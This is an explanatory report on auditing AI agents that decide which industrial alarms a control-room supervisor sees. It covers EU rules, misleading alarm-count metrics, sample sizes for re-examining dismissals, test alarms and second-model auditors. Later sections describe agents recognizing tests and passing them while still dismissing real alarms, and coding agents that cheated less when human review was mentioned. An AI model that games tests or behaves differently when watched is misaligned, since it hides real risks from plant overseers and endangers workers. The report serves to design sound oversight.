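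The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples accompanying its draft guidelines, classifies a fire-alarm control system in a data centre as high-risk. It does not classify a tool that warns a grid's control room of a possible outage as high-risk, because the tool is one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without it. An agent that decides which alarms a controller sees is more like the fire-alarm system, since the controller may have no other warning. Tools used only for cybersecurity are also exempt, including the security-alert agents that provide most of the direct evidence of wrongful dismissals.

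Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organization that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The organization must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for a yearly audit. A plant that followed the pipeline intervals would need to keep them for at least 15 months.

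Systems of a type already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether an agent that has learned new behavior since its sale has changed in design.

### Why a falling alarm count proves little

The pipeline rules require a yearly review of whether the alarm plan is effective but do not define effectiveness. Pipeline Performance Group (2017), a consultancy, asks companies how they measure it. The easiest measure is the number of alarms, which falls whenever an agent silences one, whether or not the alarm was real.

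Suppose a plant has 10,000 alarms a month, of which 200 are real, and tries two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms passed to the supervisor | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reduction in alarms | 90% | 98% |
| Real alarms dismissed | 2 | 100 |
| Share of dismissals that were wrong | 0.02% | 1% |
| False-negative rate | 1% | 50% |

Agent B has the quieter display, and half of its calls to the supervisor are about real problems, compared with about a fifth of Agent A's. Agent B's dismissals are 99% correct, but it misses half of the real alarms.

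The last two rows are easy to confuse. Re-examining dismissals gives the share that were wrong. To get the false-negative rate, which is the share of real alarms that the agent dismissed, the auditor also needs the number of real alarms it passed on. If D is the number of dismissals, r the share that were wrong, and E the number of real alarms passed on, then

false-negative rate = (D × r) / (D × r + E)

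For Agent B, that is 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%. A plant that reported only the 1% would make the agent look much safer than it is.

Definitions can also make an alarm count look better. Alday (2015), in *Control Room Management Educational Program*, asks pipeline companies whether they define "alarm" and "safety-related" to help controllers respond or to reduce the number of cases they must review each month. An agent able to reclassify alarms as alerts could shorten the auditor's list in the same way.

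Silencing a real alarm would not improve any of these measures:

- the false-negative rate, estimated from dismissals that somebody re-examines
- the share of test alarms that the agent handles correctly, with a separate figure for each alarm class
- the number of interlock trips that followed an alarm the agent had dismissed or shelved
- the hours each safety-related alarm spent silenced, including the time after a dismissal when the condition was still present

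Interlock trips are the easiest to count because the control system records them whatever the agent decides. But they are rare, and each one means the plant has already lost a layer of protection.

### How many dismissals to re-examine

Suppose a share r of dismissed alarms were real and an auditor picks n dismissals at random. The chance that none of them was real is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be no more than 5%, so

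n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

If 0.5% of the dismissed alarms were real, the formula gives 597.6, so the auditor needs to check 598 of them. The last column of the table is based on ten minutes per alarm.

| Share of dismissals that were real | Re-examinations needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 |

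A hundred hours is affordable for most plants, while 4,993 hours would keep two or three people busy for a year.

If the auditor re-examines 598 dismissals and finds nothing wrong, the plant can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.5% of the agent's dismissals are wrong. An agent that dismisses 10,000 alarms a month could still be wrong about almost 50 of them.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every real alarm in the sample. An auditor who recognized only 80% of them would need 748 re-examinations instead of 598. The formula also assumes a large pool of dismissals. If there were only 1,000 dismissals, five of them of real alarms, 450 re-examinations would be enough.

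Some cases will have no clear answer. If the pressure reading rose briefly and fell again before anyone looked, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the pressure really rose or the reading was faulty. Counting these cases as correct could overstate the agent's accuracy. With 12 of them in a sample of 598 and no confirmed errors, the share of wrong dismissals in that sample could be anything from zero to 2%. Auditors could reduce the number of such cases by re-examining dismissals within minutes and by using evidence the agent didn't choose, such as the full pressure history or a technician's visit.

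Random sampling is also slow to detect a new habit. If the auditor spreads 598 re-examinations over a year, about 50 fall in any one month. An agent that began wrongly dismissing 0.5% of alarms at the start of a month would have a 78% chance of going undetected that month.

The biggest weakness of random sampling is that it can miss alarms that seldom sound. If only one of 10,000 dismissals came from a gas detector, a sample of 598 would have a 6% chance of including it. Most of the sample would come from the alarms that sound most often. An auditor should therefore review every dismissal of an alarm that warns of grave consequences and sample the rest at random. If a plant has 30 such dismissals a month, reviewing them all takes about five hours.

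### Test alarms

Some of the most serious alarms may not sound for years, so there are no dismissals of them to review. Plant staff can instead give the agent test alarms that they know require a response.

Test alarms can also measure the false-negative rate with far less work. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real, and an agent dismisses one in ten of the real alarms and nearly all of the false ones. Only about one in 10,000 of its dismissals is then wrong, so an auditor would have to re-examine about 30,000 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. With test alarms, 29 would be enough, because an agent that dismisses one in ten real alarms has only a 4.7% chance of passing all 29. But the result applies only to faults like the ones tested. Passing 29 versions of a stuck outlet valve, for example, is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a loss of cooling water.

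In the most complete test, a technician applies pressure to the transmitter. This checks the wiring, the alarm system and the agent together, but it can be dangerous if the agent responds by stopping the feed or if the vessel's pressure really rises during the test. So the plant would have to block the agent's commands and have a person watch the vessel. Night-time tests that woke the supervisor would also be false alarms of a sort, and enough of them could teach the supervisor to ignore the agent's calls.

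Testing a copy of the agent on readings from a recorded or simulated fault avoids most of these problems. The copy needs the same instructions, notes and records as the working agent, because a habit of ignoring one transmitter may exist only in the notes, and a copy without them would pass the test.

Telling the working agent about the tests its copy failed could also help with one-sided feedback. The agent should record them as tests, though, or it will overestimate how often the alarm is real. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it leads to needless checks.

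### Whether an agent can recognize a test

An agent that can tell test alarms from ordinary ones may pass every test and go on dismissing real alarms. This need not involve deception. Suppose a test raises the reading on the vessel's main pressure gauge but leaves the second gauge at 8 bar. An agent that checks both will conclude, as a good operator would, that the main gauge is wrong. The auditor would be mistaken to count this as a miss. A fair test has to change every related reading as a real fault would, so recorded faults are usually better material than invented ones.

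An agent can also recognize a test by its timing or wording, for example if tests always come at ten o'clock on the first Monday of the month. Two experiments with coding agents, neither involving alarms, offer some evidence that such clues could affect behavior. Sonnet 5.5 cheated less in Ghosh's experiment when a notice mentioned human review, and the learned cheating in *Countdown-Code* mostly disappeared when the instructions changed.

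An auditor can check whether test alarms are recognizable by mixing them with ordinary ones and asking engineers, or another model, to pick out the tests. If they do better than chance, the agent may be able to as well. The auditor can also compare the agent's test results with the re-examined sample of its dismissals. If the agent catches 99% of test alarms but the sample suggests that it dismisses a fifth of real alarms in the same class, the tests are either recognizable or too easy.

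Random re-examination doesn't have this weakness, because the auditor chooses the cases after the agent has made its decisions. If the agent knows that the auditor could check any dismissal, it may be more careful with all of them, which would be a further benefit.

### A second model as the auditor

A language model could read all 10,000 of a month's dismissals in the time a person takes to read a few dozen. Its ability to find the wrong ones depends on how far it shares the mistakes of the model that made them. In *OperAItor*, the least convincing check was having the same model judge the agent's plans.

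Suppose 50 of the 10,000 dismissals are wrong. An auditor that catches 80% of them reports 40 errors and misses ten. A copy of the agent that reads the same evidence might repeat 40 of the mistakes and report only ten. The second audit is worse, but its lower error count would make the agent look four times safer.

An auditing model from a different developer may share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but giving the auditor different evidence probably helps more. If the agent dismissed an alarm because it trusted the second gauge, which had frozen at 8 bar, any model given only the agent's account and that gauge is likely to agree. The auditing model should have its own read-only access to the plant's history and form a view before it sees the agent's reasons. Its results should go to someone whose performance isn't judged by the alarm count.

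The plant can test the auditing model with deliberately wrong dismissals, much as it would test human reviewers with wrong drafts. People still need to check some of the dismissals the model approves, because only those can show what it misses. Otherwise the plant will again have one-sided feedback, this time about its auditor. A plant with time for 100 re-examinations a month might use half on dismissals the model flagged and half on a random sample of those it approved.
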